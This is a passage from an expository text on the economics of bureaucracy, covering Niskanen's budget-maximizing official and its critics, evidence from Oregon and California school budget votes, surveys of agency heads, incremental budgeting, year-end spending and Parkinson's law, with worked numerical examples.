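| What the official's rewards depend on | Inspections | Budget | Least cost | Discretionary budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 166.7 | $19,400 | $19,400 | $0 |
| Output and spare money equally | 111.1 | $16,000 | $11,400 | $4,600 |
| Spare money only | 83.3 | $13,200 | $8,000 | $5,200 |

An official who cares only about spare money asks for a much smaller budget than one who wants the largest budget possible, because each inspection beyond the 83rd costs more than it brings in. The council then gets the number of inspections it would choose if it knew the costs, rather than too many, but pays about 65 percent too much for them. This motive also fits the idea of power-seeking more closely, since the official holds resources that the task does not require.

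Civil service rules generally stop officials from taking the spare money as pay. Weimer explains that they take it in other forms, such as not having to keep everyone fully occupied. They also have reason to hide it, because a sponsor that discovered the true cost could cut the next budget. Niskanen suggested that senior officials share the benefits with the subordinates who could reveal the true cost. A subordinate who informed the sponsor would then give up a comfortable job for a small chance of promotion.

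The revision made the theory more plausible but harder to test, because discretionary budgets, unlike total budgets, are not public. Niskanen also acknowledged that some officials are zealots for their bureau's output, and said he had been a zealot for efficiency when he worked in government.

### What the sponsor can do

Even an official who wants the largest possible budget may not get it. Miller and Moe (1983) object in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* that the sponsor in Niskanen's model behaves irrationally, because it reveals the most it would pay and then lets the official choose.

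Thompson had suggested that the council could defend itself simply by paying the same amount for every inspection, equal to the value of the last one. If the official offers 166.7 inspections, the council pays $33 for each, or about $5,600 in total, far too little to cover the cost. The official's best offer is then 100 inspections for $10,000, the same as competing firms would provide, and the council keeps its $5,000 surplus. If the most urgent inspection is worth $400, the official would offer 200 for $40,000, fewer than the 260 that competing firms would provide, and $15,000 of that budget would be wasted. Conybeare concludes that Niskanen's claim of overproduction depends on the all-or-nothing offer, and that without it a bureau may produce too little.

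Miller and Moe add that the council can do better by hiding how much it values inspections and asking the official how many the bureau would supply at each possible price. An official who does not know what the council is willing to pay has nothing to gain by lying. At $100 each, for example, the bureau can afford exactly 100 inspections. Promising fewer would reduce the budget, and promising more would leave the bureau unable to deliver. The official therefore reveals the true average cost, and the council chooses 83.3 inspections for about $8,000.

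Miller and Moe call this the best output for society, but Conybeare says they use the wrong standard and that the competitive output of 100 is best. The answer depends on why costs rise. If more inspections only raise inspectors' pay, the extra cost is partly a gain to them, and 100 is right. If each additional inspection takes more labour, 83.3 is right.

Officials learn something about how much a council values their services from every budget it approves, so the council cannot hide this forever. But elections change the council's members and what they want. The council also makes the final decision and can require officials to state their costs first.

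The sponsor can also investigate costs directly. In a model by Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe, the sponsor pays for audits until another would cost more than it saves. Suppose the first audit saves $100,000, each later one saves $10,000 less than the one before, and every audit costs $35,000. The sponsor will order seven audits, spend $245,000 to recover $490,000, and tolerate the remaining $60,000 of excess spending.

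Niskanen replied that legislators have little reason to order even that many audits. If a US House member's district pays 1/435 of federal taxes, an audit that saves $100,000 saves the district about $230, and the member could spend the time helping constituents instead. In his model, spreading the savings across districts makes the gap between actual cost and the lowest possible cost up to 21 times as large as it would be if one district received all the savings. He thought the real effect was smaller because party leaders reward some members for monitoring.

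Niskanen also argued that legislators join the committees whose services they want most. Members from farming districts, for example, seek seats on the agriculture committee and then agree with agriculture officials that their budget should be larger. Miller and Moe answer that studies of Congress describe its appropriations committees as frugal, but they also work out what would happen if Niskanen were right.

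Suppose a legislature is divided into three equal groups that share the taxes equally. The first inspection is worth $200 in total: $133 to the group that controls the committee, $67 to a middle group and nothing to the third. The committee needs the votes of the middle group, which will accept any proposal that does not leave it worse off. The bureau then produces 166.7 inspections, as in Niskanen's original result, and hiding the committee's valuation makes no difference. But if the first inspection is worth only $40 to the middle group and $160 to the committee's group, the legislature approves just 60 inspections, which is too few. Members could still trade votes across bills to obtain more inspections.

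All these results assume that rejecting a budget leaves the sponsor with nothing. In practice, an agency may keep last year's budget. If the council would still have 30 inspections at cost after a refusal, it would accept no more than 136.7. If it would still have last year's 100, it would accept no increase. In 1979, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied votes in which the public chooses between an agency's proposal and a fixed fallback. Conybeare reports that spending in their model is especially high when the fallback is lower than the typical voter wants.

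### Senior officials who prefer small offices

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, set out to refute the economic theory of bureaucracy but ended up developing his own version of it. Dollery and Hamburger describe his version as better suited to countries such as Britain and Australia. The economist Alan Peacock observed that in Britain a minister, rather than a civil servant, asks the Treasury for money, and the minister may not want what Niskanen's official wants.

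Dunleavy also rejected the idea that one official decides for the whole bureau. A larger budget benefits many staff, mostly in the lower ranks, who gain jobs and chances of promotion. But senior officials do most of the arguing for it, and they could spend that effort improving their own positions instead. Each may therefore leave the arguing to someone else, so the bureau asks for less than its staff would collectively like.

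How much officials gain from a larger budget also depends on which type of budget grows. Dunleavy separated a bureau's core budget, which pays for its own staff and running costs, from its bureau budget, which covers everything it is directly responsible for, and its programme budget, which also includes money it passes to other public bodies. Suppose a pensions office pays out $1 billion a year and spends $20 million on itself. A 10 percent rise in pensions would add $100 million to its spending and probably require a long argument with the finance ministry, but would give its officials almost nothing. A fire service that spends its whole $100 million budget on its own crews and stations would gain $10 million of staff and equipment from a 10 percent rise.

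Dunleavy therefore expected officials to seek larger budgets mainly in agencies that spend most of their money on their own operations, such as those that deliver services, regulate industries or collect taxes. Officials have less reason to do so in agencies that mainly pay benefits, award contracts or fund other public bodies.

Patrick Dunleavy expected senior officials to put more effort into what he called bureau-shaping than into increasing their budgets. He argued that they prefer interesting work close to ministers, with wide discretion, few layers of hierarchy and no routine management. The head of a department with 5,000 clerks and 50 policy advisers might move the clerks into a separate agency and keep the advisers. The department would lose 99 percent of its staff and much of its budget, but its head would have more time to influence policy and might therefore gain power.

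Niskanen's model predicts that each bureau will grow steadily, according to Dollery and Hamburger, while Dunleavy's predicts that small policy units will multiply as routine work moves elsewhere.

### Calculation, habit and promotion

All these officials have a plan, and Niskanen's official directly calculates the largest possible budget. Such officials should respond when their rewards change, like the director who submits a flat request once growth would mean losing a post. Niskanen proposed cutting the pay of a bureau's top 5 percent of staff whenever its budget rose without an increase in output.

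The official could reach much the same budget by habit as by calculation. Suppose the inspection bureau starts with 100 inspections and $10,000. Every year the official asks for 3 percent more, promises as many extra inspections as the money will buy, and stops only when the council refuses. If the council approves any budget that is better than having no inspections, the budget reaches $19,161 after 22 years and the council refuses the next increase. That budget is within 2 percent of Niskanen's answer, even though the official doesn't know how much anyone values the inspections. But if the council compares each request with last year's budget, it refuses the first increase, because the next inspection is worth $100 and adds $125 to the cost.

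Habits can also restrain a bureau. Miller and Moe treat the flat price per unit as a rule of thumb and argue that it protects the legislature even if members adopted it by accident or out of tradition. They warn that budget reforms in which legislators spell out their goals may help officials get more money.

Rules inside a bureau don't settle how much it should cost, either. Makris considers bureaus that run on standard operating procedures, such as a pensions office that calculates each payment with a fixed formula. Supervisors can easily check whether the staff follow the formula, but only the staff may know whether another ten computers would speed up the work. Makris finds that when a legislature cannot tell a cheap bureau from an expensive one, it often does best to ask one for too much output and the other for too little.

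Promotion could also spread budget-seeking among officials who never calculate its benefits. Niskanen remarked that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their bureaus' budgets. Suppose half of all junior managers habitually ask for more money, and those who do are twice as likely to be promoted at each level. They would make up two thirds of managers one level up, four fifths two levels up, and eight ninths three levels up. This process selects people rather than agencies, and it works only if those who decide promotions keep rewarding larger budgets. It may also weaken as a bureau ages, since Downs expected older bureaus to fill up with "conservers", who would rather keep what they have than risk it for more.

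## Do officials in fact maximize their budgets?

Economists can check part of Niskanen's theory without asking officials what they want. The theory predicts that demand for a bureau's services is elastic, meaning that the quantity changes by a larger percentage than the price. In the earlier example, new software cut the average cost of an inspection by about 6 percent, the bureau carried out 8 percent more inspections, and its budget rose. Demand is elastic in the theory because the official always takes the most that the sponsor would pay, and this amount rises with every extra inspection that has any value.

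In *Budget-maximizing governmental agencies*, McGuire (1981) compared this prediction, and another about agencies' demand for labour, with existing research on government spending and found support for neither. A later estimate for Oregon schools also suggests that demand is not elastic, since a 10 percent higher cost to taxpayers was associated with only about 3.4 percent less spending.

This counts against Niskanen's theory only where costs limit the budget. A bureau with money to waste keeps the same budget when its costs fall, so its demand would not look elastic. Estimates of elasticity can also be badly wrong. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied school districts in New York, where the state matched local spending only up to $1,200 per student. Districts that chose to spend more faced a higher price for each extra dollar. Spending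 looked almost unresponsive to price in an ordinary regression, but much more responsive when the method accounted for the districts' choice.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a more direct test, because voters there had to approve any school budget above a fixed fallback amount. A district's officials wrote the proposal and could try again if it failed, up to eight times in some years. If they never won a vote, the district received only the fallback amount, which in many places was too little to run the schools, and some schools closed for several months.

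Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, assumed that the officials who write such proposals want as much spending as possible. Suppose the typical voter wants to spend $900 per student, and dislikes a budget that is too high just as much as one that is too low by the same amount. This voter will accept any budget up to

2 × $900 − fallback.

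With a fallback of $700, officials can get $1,100 per student, and with a fallback of $400 they can get $1,400. If they proposed what the typical voter wanted, the budget would be $900 in both cases. A link between low fallbacks and high spending would therefore suggest that officials take advantage of their control over the ballot.

In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) looked for this link in 111 districts that voted in 1971. After adjusting for family income, the cost to taxpayers and the number of students per family, they found that proposals were about 14 percent higher in districts whose fallback was just below $211 per student than in districts whose fallback was just above it. They estimated this threshold from the data and interpreted it as the minimum needed to keep schools open.

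Above the threshold, however, proposals were about 1.8 percent higher where the fallback was 10 percent higher, while the simple formula predicts they would be lower. Romer and Rosenthal had shown that a higher fallback could either raise or lower proposals when officials are unsure who will vote. The support for their theory in these data therefore comes mainly from the threat of closure.

Officials also benefited from voters' ignorance of state aid, which averaged $229 per student. Voters approved as much local tax as they would have without the aid, so each dollar of aid added a dollar to school spending. In nearly every district, a voter who had counted the aid would also have seen that the fallback was above the threshold. The researchers inferred this ignorance from spending and did not ask voters what they knew.

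The officials seem to have judged fairly well how much voters would approve. A typical first proposal won 53.5 percent of the vote, and Ladha and colleagues estimated that asking for another $50 per student would have reduced this to 44.6 percent.

Voters rejected the first proposal in 42 districts. Officials put the same budget back on the ballot in 16 of these districts, asked for slightly more in three, and cut their request by more than 2 percent in only ten. All 42 districts passed a budget by the fourth vote.

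Officials may resubmit a rejected budget out of habit, or they may have planned to. Daniel Rubinfeld studied a Michigan district where voters rejected a school budget and then passed an identical one, apparently because more women with school-age children voted the second time. Officials who expected this would have had no reason to ask for less.

### When the voting rules change

Districts with low fallbacks may differ from others in ways that the 1971 data do not record. A change in Oregon's rules avoids much of this problem. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in dollars, even if voters rejected its budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used the change to test the theory again in *The twilight of the setter?* and found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with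 the fallback.

In the example, officials could not get more than $900 if the fallback were $900. But the safety net did not rise with prices. If prices went up by 4 percent, the voter would want to spend $936 to buy the same schooling, and would accept up to $972 rather than return to $900. Inflation would therefore have restored a little of officials' leverage each year.

California changed its rules in the other direction in November 2000, when voters reduced the share of votes needed to pass a school construction bond from two thirds to 55 percent. *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding* (Grosz and Milton, 2022) compares school and community college districts with local governments that the change did not affect, using data on more than 4,000 local elections over two decades. The districts were no more likely to propose a bond, but their proposals grew by $48 per resident,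 or 59 percent. The amount voters approved more than doubled, rising by $57 per resident.

These officials clearly wanted more than the old rule had allowed, but they did not ask for as much as they could get. The median proposal won about 70 percent of the vote before the change, only three points more than it needed, and about 64 percent afterwards, nine points more. Officials who wanted the largest possible bond and could predict the vote would have aimed for just over 55 percent after the change. Grosz and Milton cite an earlier study of school bonds by Balsdon, Brunner and Rueben, who found that school boards want to spend more than voters do but avoid proposals that might fail.

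The larger bonds may also have been closer to what most voters wanted, since the old rule let just over a third of voters block a proposal. Spending totals are always ambiguous in this way because they reflect both officials' wishes and voters' demands.

Officials also behave differently from place to place. In the New York study of 544 districts in 1975–76, large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small ones stayed closer to what the typical voter wanted. Romer and colleagues had expected officials in large districts to be more ambitious, but acknowledged that voters there may also have more varied preferences. In Oregon, Stevens and Mason's *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996) found that both voters' characteristics and officials' decisions influenced spending between 1981 and 1986. Large districts there used state aid in place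 of local property taxes, whereas a budget maximizer would have kept the taxes and added the aid if voters were willing to pay.

### Do officials earn more when their agencies grow?

None of these votes shows why officials want more money. A superintendent might ask for a larger budget to hire better teachers or to earn a higher salary. Niskanen's theory includes salary as one reason, and researchers can check whether officials' salaries rise when their budgets grow.

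Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, found no significant positive link between an agency's growth and its employees' pay. They describe the study more fully in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994). They compared pay in 1980 and 1985 for a sample of 15,000 white-collar federal employees in 45 agencies. Only one of their many tests gave a significant positive result. In that test, an agency would have had to double in size for salaries to rise by 4.4 percent, or $2,200 for someone earning $50,000. This link disappeared when they left out the Department of Defense.

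Johnson and Libecap attribute the result to the civil service rules. These employees are on a national pay scale, and nearly all of them get the same percentage raise. Promotion depends heavily on seniority, and outsiders can compete for jobs at every grade, so a growing agency may fill its new senior posts with people from elsewhere.

Staff could raise their pay more easily by other means. Supervisors often moved jobs into a higher grade than the work justified, and the average grade rose from 8.16 in 1980 to 8.39 in 1984. Johnson and Libecap estimate that this gave the typical employee about 3 percent more pay than Congress had authorized.

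If growth does little for salaries, employees also have little reason to vote for it. Johnson and Libecap found that federal employees were no more likely to vote than similar people in private jobs, although state and local employees were. A chapter by Blais, Blake and Dion in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat*, a 1991 collection of research on Niskanen's theory, found at most a modest tendency among American public employees to favour Democrats, whom the researchers took to be the party of larger government. An earlier survey in Michigan found that state employees, like other voters, wanted state spending to fall.

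The salary test has a serious gap because Niskanen's theory is about the people who run agencies, and most of the employees in the sample had no say in their agency's budget request. In *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy* (1994), Johnson and Libecap themselves separate political appointees, senior career officials and ordinary staff as groups with different incentives. A 1978 law had moved most top career managers into the Senior Executive Service, which had its own pay rules, so the sample probably included few of them.

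Pay is only one possible reward. Law & Liberty's *The Problem of Bureaucracy* accepts the evidence on salaries, but argues that officials' interest in status leads them to expand their department's powers. An official who has run a large programme may also find a better job outside government, a gain that a study of federal pay would not measure.

### What officials say they want

*Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats* (Bowling, Cho and Wright, 2004) draws on eight surveys of the heads of US state agencies, conducted between 1964 and 1998. The answers ranged widely in every survey. A substantial share of agency heads wanted no expansion in their own agency's programmes and spending, or in the state's budget as a whole.

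Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, analysed about 9,500 responses from 1974 to 2008 to find what distinguishes these officials. Their data overlap with the earlier series. Governors, the groups an agency serves, state budget rules and the state's finances all influenced whether an agency head wanted growth.

Federal executives gave similar answers. Dolan (2002), in *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?*, compared the views of Senior Executive Service members with those of the public and found that the executives preferred less spending in most broad categories, including those their own departments handled.

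These answers are evidence against the claim that all officials want larger budgets, but they may understate how many do, because officials know that asking for more money can look selfish. Arapis and Bowling also point out that what officials request can differ from what they want. An agency head who is content with the present budget may still ask for 5 percent more because the governor usually cuts every request by 5 percent.

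Dolan's comparison has another weakness. Members of the public can ask for more spending on schools, roads and hospitals without saying which taxes should pay for it, while a federal executive is more likely to think about the cost. Officials could therefore want less spending than the public does and still want larger budgets than they have now.

Hidden self-interest doesn't easily explain why officials' answers vary with their state's budget rules and finances, unless their honesty varies too. It seems more likely that at least some officials base what they want on what they think is affordable and useful.

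Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, concluded that Niskanen's theory had shown limited validity in most tests. Burke's own study of state agency heads found that those who emphasized the public interest, accountability and openness about budgets wanted less growth. Officials who wanted to make a good impression might give all of these answers, so the result is better evidence that these views occur together than of what causes them.

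The surveys and spending studies mostly concern the size of the whole budget, so they hardly test Niskanen's revised theory, in which officials want money beyond what their work requires. An agency head who tells a researcher that the budget is large enough might be satisfied because it allows a light workload.

### Officials in Chile and Pakistan

Cornejo Rallo (2021), in *Controlando al "burócrata maximizador del presupuesto"*, argues that Chile's budget controls are based on the assumption that public managers will spend as much as they can. The budget law limits how many staff an agency may employ and how much it may spend on them. The essay does not test the theory statistically, and lawmakers' expectation of such behaviour does not prove that it is common.

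Costs can rise even if nobody wants a larger agency. Chilean agency heads can move contract staff to a higher pay grade. They may do so because a staff association asks, because a good employee is about to leave, or because the old pay seems unfair. Money saved while posts are vacant hides the cost. Suppose an agency has 100 posts that each pay $20,000, and four are empty. The head could use the $80,000 saved to give 40 people a raise of $2,000. Once the agency fills the empty posts, its pay bill is 4 percent higher than it would have been without the raises, and next year's budget may have to cover the increase.

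In *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants*, Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 1,000 senior officials in Pakistan to choose their top two priorities from nine, such as education or health care. Each official then divided money between the two several times, as the researchers changed how much of one an official had to give up to get more of the other. Most choices were consistent with a stable set of policy goals, though the goals varied a great deal between officials. Because the researchers fixed the budget, the experiment cannot show whether these officials would have asked for more. But it suggests that many senior officials care what the money is for, which would give them a reason to want a larger budget even if their salaries stayed the same.

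### The motive and the agenda

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Niskanen's. Some officials seek larger budgets. They are most likely to get them when they alone write the proposal and the people voting on it either face a bad fallback if they reject it or don't know how much money is already available. Officials can also get more when a proposal needs fewer votes to pass, as in California. Changes to the voting rules had large effects in Oregon and California. Researchers who looked for a motive common to all officials found that the rewards for increasing budgets were weak and that officials' wishes varied widely.

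Oregon's school officials probably wanted about as much money in 1988 as in 1986, but the safety net had taken away much of their leverage. The old rules would have equally helped a superintendent who cared only about teaching and one who wanted a bigger office, because either could have told voters that the schools might close.

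## Can budgets and staffs grow by rule of thumb?

Oregon's safety net let a school district keep last year's level of spending if voters rejected its budget. In most governments, the next budget request also starts from last year's figure. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky interviewed many US federal officials and built a theory of budgeting on this habit in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964). He argued that nobody could review the whole federal budget from scratch every year, so officials accept most of last year's budget without discussion and debate a small change to it.

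Scholars call this incremental budgeting. An agency's "base" is the amount everyone expects it to keep, and its "fair share" is the part of any general increase it expects to receive. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) lists three reasons incrementalists gave for budgeting this way. Officials can easily reverse a small change that turns out badly, they want to know roughly what to expect from one another, and the many institutions involved have to compromise.

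Wildavsky used figures that another political scientist, Richard Fenno, had collected on 37 domestic agencies over twelve years. Of 444 yearly appropriations, 233 differed from the previous year's by 10 percent or less. Another 31 differed by more than 50 percent, and later critics considered these large changes important.

### Two multipliers

In 1966 Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Wildavsky turned the theory into equations. The simplest pair, in slightly altered notation, is

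Rₜ = βAₜ₋₁ + a random influence,

Aₜ = αRₜ + a random influence,

where Rₜ is the agency's request for year t and Aₜ is the amount Congress appropriates. The agency asks for a fixed multiple, β, of what it got last year, and Congress grants a fixed fraction, α, of the request. Without the random influences, the budget is multiplied by αβ each year.

Suppose an agency with a $100 million budget always asks for 10 percent more than it got last year, and Congress always grants 96 percent of the request. The agency asks for $110 million and gets $105.6 million, so its budget grows by 5.6 percent. At that rate the budget doubles in about 13 years, even though Congress cuts every request and neither side chose the growth rate or the doubling.

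| Request, compared with last year's budget | Share of request granted | Yearly change | Budget after 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110% | 96% | +5.6% | $203m |
| 105% | 96% | +0.8% | $111m |
| 110% | 91% | +0.1% | $101m |
| 110% | 88% | −3.2% | $66m |

The rules produce growth only if α is larger than 1/β. If an agency always asks for 10 percent more, Congress can keep its budget constant by granting 90.9 percent of each request. With inflation of 3 percent, the agency in the first row can buy only about 2.5 percent more each year.

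Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky compared several versions of the equations with the records of 56 non-defense agencies from 1947 to 1963. In some versions, an agency could react to last year's cut, or Congress could react to an unusual request. The simple pair of equations fit the records best for most agencies, and the correlations between predicted and actual figures were mostly above 0.9.

An agency's figures sometimes followed one pair of multipliers for several years and then another. Many of these changes came soon after Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953. The rules seem to have been stable until a new government had reason to reconsider them.

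Dempster and Wildavsky (1980) argue in *Modelling the U.S. Federal Spending Process* that spending falls less in restrictive periods than it rose beforehand, so each cycle starts from a higher base. For example, a budget that rose by 8 percent a year for four years and then fell by 3 percent a year for two would still be 28 percent larger than at the start.

The equations would also fit the behavior of an official who had calculated that asking for 10 percent more was the best way to get 5.6 percent more. Davis and his co-authors claimed only that the results resembled those that simple rules would produce.

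### A good fit without a strategy

A high correlation is weak evidence for any particular rule. Suppose the agency requests a random amount each year, between last year's budget and 20 percent more, and Congress grants 96 percent of the request. After sixteen years the budget will probably have more than doubled. Because requests and appropriations both rose, the correlation between each request and the previous year's appropriation would usually exceed 0.95, even though the agency used no fixed multiplier.

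Wanat (1974), in *Bases of Budgetary Incrementalism*, used similar tests to show that the correlations could not support claims about strategy. He also objected that the equations multiply an agency's whole budget, whereas officials described an accepted base with a separate increase on top.

Wanat's own explanation relied on the distinction in the agencies' budget papers between mandatory and programmatic increases. Mandatory increases cover costs imposed on an agency, such as a pay rise that Congress has already approved, and programmatic increases pay for new or larger activities. Congress granted the mandatory increases almost automatically. Wanat found that these small increases were enough to explain why requests always rose and why each appropriation exceeded the last.

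Suppose that, of the extra $10 million the agency requests, $3 million is for higher pay and $7 million is for new work. If Congress grants the full pay increase and $2.6 million for new work, the budget rises by 5.6 percent, as in the table. If Congress grants only the pay increase, the budget still rises by 3 percent. This second case is growth by stored rule, but it hardly counts as power-seeking, since the agency is paying the same staff more.

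A steady total can also hide much conflict. In *Policy and Priority in the Budgetary Process*, Natchez and Bupp (1973) followed 23 programs of the US Atomic Energy Commission over fifteen years. Bupp had worked at the commission and had access to its internal financial records. They found intense competition between programs, even though federal agencies' totals were very stable. If one program grows from $50 million to $70 million while another shrinks from $50 million to $35.6 million, their total rises by only 5.6 percent.

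Natchez and Bupp therefore rejected the idea that a bureaucracy simply repeats what it did last year. They compared program managers, who struggled to build support for their own projects, to nineteenth-century capitalists. Managers had to fight for money even to keep an existing program going. This evidence is consistent with stable budget totals, but it shows that officials were making plans within those totals. The rule may have determined how much money the agency got, and the managers' plans may have determined how it was spent.

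### Long calm and large jumps

John Padgett proposed a different rule of thumb. In his theory of serial judgment, a budget official starts from the existing amount, considers a short list of alternatives in order, and stops at the first that seems acceptable. This is a form of Simon's satisficing. Ibrahim (2016), in *Bounded Rationality and Budgeting*, notes that Padgett shared Wildavsky's assumption that officials cannot analyse everything.

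Suppose an official who has decided to cut a program considers cuts of 5 percent, 10 percent, 15 percent and so on, and takes the first that seems adequate. If the official has an even chance of accepting each option, half of such programs lose 5 percent, a quarter lose 10 percent, and one in sixteen loses 25 percent or more. The official follows the same procedure every time, and the occasional severe cut happens because several milder options in a row seemed inadequate.

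Padgett (1980), in *Bounded Rationality in Budgetary Research*, tested the theory on internal budget office documents about domestic programs under Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson, and found that it fitted better than the incremental theory. Routine decisions can therefore produce a large change, so a large change does not prove that someone abandoned the routine and began to plan.

Jones and Baumgartner calculated the yearly percentage change, after inflation, in each category of US federal budget authority from 1947 to 2003. The typical program grew by about 4 percent a year. If officials had added 4 percent and made many small, unrelated adjustments, the changes would have formed a bell curve around that figure. The actual distribution had far more tiny changes and far more enormous ones than a bell curve would.

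Jones and Baumgartner attribute the pattern to limited attention. Policymakers receive more information than they can use, so they watch a few indicators and neglect the rest until a problem becomes impossible to ignore. Then they overcorrect. In one simulation, Jones and Baumgartner added up five random indicators and measured the kurtosis of the results, which shows how common extreme values are and is 3 for a bell curve. Kurtosis was 2.94 when the indicators had equal weights and 5.65 when one had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each.

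They go too far in concluding that any departure from a bell curve rules out a purely incremental process. Their data pool many kinds of program, some steadier than others. Suppose each program's yearly changes follow a bell curve, but typically vary by 5 percentage points in half the programs and by 30 in the other half. Even without any lapse of attention, the pooled changes would have a kurtosis of about 5.7, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

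Other evidence makes the jumps hard to dismiss as an accident of the data. Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, found that removing potentially misleading series from the US figures changed the distribution's shape only slightly. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports mostly small changes with occasional large ones in many Western democracies, under both presidents and prime ministers, and describes the distribution with a formula called a power function. However, Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, caution that the graphs researchers often use to identify such formulas can mislead.

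Institutions seem to affect the size of the jumps. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* that, within each country they studied, changes were more extreme in institutions where decisions were harder to reach. When many people must agree on a policy, small problems may not be worth the trouble of a new decision, so pressure can build until it brings a large change.

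Large jumps in a budget make it harder to tell how much of its growth comes from a rule of thumb. A budget that rises by 4 percent a year is 2.2 times as large after twenty years. A budget that rises by 1 percent in nineteen of those years and by 80 percent in the other, perhaps after a war or a scandal, grows by about the same amount. A rule of thumb accounts for all the growth in the first case, but only about a quarter of it in the second.

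### Money that expires

Many agencies lose any money they have not spent by the end of the financial year, so they have a reason to spend it on almost anything useful. Suppose an office holds back $1 million of its $12 million budget in case of an emergency, and none occurs. Two weeks before the deadline, the office is better off spending the $1 million on software worth only $400,000 to it than returning the money.

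Returning the money could also reduce next year's budget. If the office asks for 10 percent more than it spent, it will request $13.2 million after buying the software but only $12.1 million after returning the money. Spending the last $1 million keeps the base for the next request higher, which can keep unneeded money in the budget for years, though it does not in itself make the office larger.

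In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) measured year-end spending using records of US federal contracts. Agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the financial year as in an average week during the rest of the year. The last week accounted for nearly 9 percent of the year's contract spending, compared with about 2 percent if agencies had spent evenly.

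A late surge in spending is not necessarily wasteful, because an agency that keeps a reserve for emergencies can spend what is left only late in the year. Liebman and Mahoney therefore looked at quality ratings for 686 large information technology projects. Those that began in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating, depending on the statistical method. Some may have been difficult projects that would have started late anyway, but haste and a shortage of good ideas are more likely explanations for such a large difference.

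The Department of Justice is a useful comparison because it had special authority to move unspent money into a fund for later capital purchases. Its technology spending surged only slightly at year-end, and the one major technology contract it issued in the last quarter was rated well above average. One department and one contract are limited evidence, but the result is what one would expect if the deadline causes the rush.

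An official who buys the software is responding sensibly to the rule. If the office could carry the $1 million forward, the same official would probably save it for something better. The legislature also has reason to set the deadline, since agencies that build up reserves depend less on its yearly approval.

### Parkinson's law

The idea that organizations use up whatever they have predates these studies. *Parkinson's Law* (Parkinson, 1955) begins with the observation that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion". Its example is an elderly lady who takes all day to send a postcard that a busy man would send in three minutes. C. Northcote Parkinson, a historian, wrote the essay for *The Economist* partly as a joke, but he proposed two specific mechanisms.

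Officials want more subordinates and fewer rivals. Suppose an official, A, feels overworked. A could share the work with a colleague, B, but B would then become a competitor for promotion. A therefore asks for two assistants, C and D, each of whom will keep the other in check. When C complains of overwork, C gets two assistants as well, and D must have two to match.

Officials also make work for one another. Seven people now do what A once did alone, and all of them are busy. They draft replies, pass files around and correct each other's drafts, and A goes home late after rewriting a letter that A could have written in the first place.

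Parkinson's officials are less ambitious than Niskanen's official, who calculates the largest budget the sponsor would approve. Each plans only to avoid a rival and get some help, and none of them planned the office of seven that results.

Parkinson's best-known evidence came from the Admiralty, which ran the British navy. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of large warships in commission fell from 62 to 20 and the number of sailors from 146,000 to 100,000, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. Parkinson also counted the Colonial Office's staff, which grew from 372 in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, although he thought the empire was shrinking for much of that time.

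These figures only weakly support a law. Warships are a poor measure of office work, and Britain scrapped many of its largest under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Submarines, aircraft and radio needed administrators, and the First World War left many pensions and accounts to manage. The Colonial Office was never responsible for India, the largest territory to leave the empire in those years, and laws passed in 1940 and 1945 gave it new development programs to run in the remaining colonies. Parkinson also picked only offices that had grown.

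The growth rates are less regular than they look. Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, give 6 percent a year for both the Colonial Office and the navy's dockyard staff. The Colonial Office figure leaves out the Second World War. Over the whole nineteen years, Colonial Office staff grew by 8.2 percent a year. The number of Admiralty officials rose at a compound rate of about 4.2 percent a year.

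Klimek and colleagues considered Parkinson's essays too informal to test as they stood, but clear enough to turn into equations. In their model, a junior official has a probability p of promotion each year, and every promotion brings r new subordinates. A fraction γ of staff leave early, and the rest retire after a fixed number of years. Each promotion removes one person from the junior ranks and adds r, so, before retirements,

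yearly growth = (r − 1)p − γ.

Suppose 5 percent of junior officials are promoted each year, 1 percent of staff leave, and each promotion brings two subordinates. Staff numbers then grow by 4 percent a year, or about 3.8 percent if officials retire after forty years. Retirement makes little difference because most junior officials have been promoted or have left before then. If each promotion brings only one subordinate, the office shrinks by at least 1 percent a year. Ignoring retirements, staff numbers stay constant if each promotion brings an average of 1.2 subordinates.

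This equation has no term for the amount of work, so an office that followed the rule would grow by the same percentage whether its workload doubled or disappeared. That makes the model a clear case of expansion by stored rule. But Klimek and colleagues assumed the rule and worked out its consequences without showing that offices follow it. The model also leaves out the sponsor, who must agree to pay for the new subordinates.

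### Rules that limit growth

A rule of thumb can hold a budget down as mechanically as another can raise it. *A Process Model of Budgeting in a Public School System* uses a computer to simulate how school administrators in a large city set their operating budget. They make preliminary decisions on departments' requests, add a general pay rise and debt payments, and compare the total with forecast revenue. They then use one set of procedures to remove any deficit and another to distribute any surplus, so departments' budgets depend on revenue as well as on their requests.

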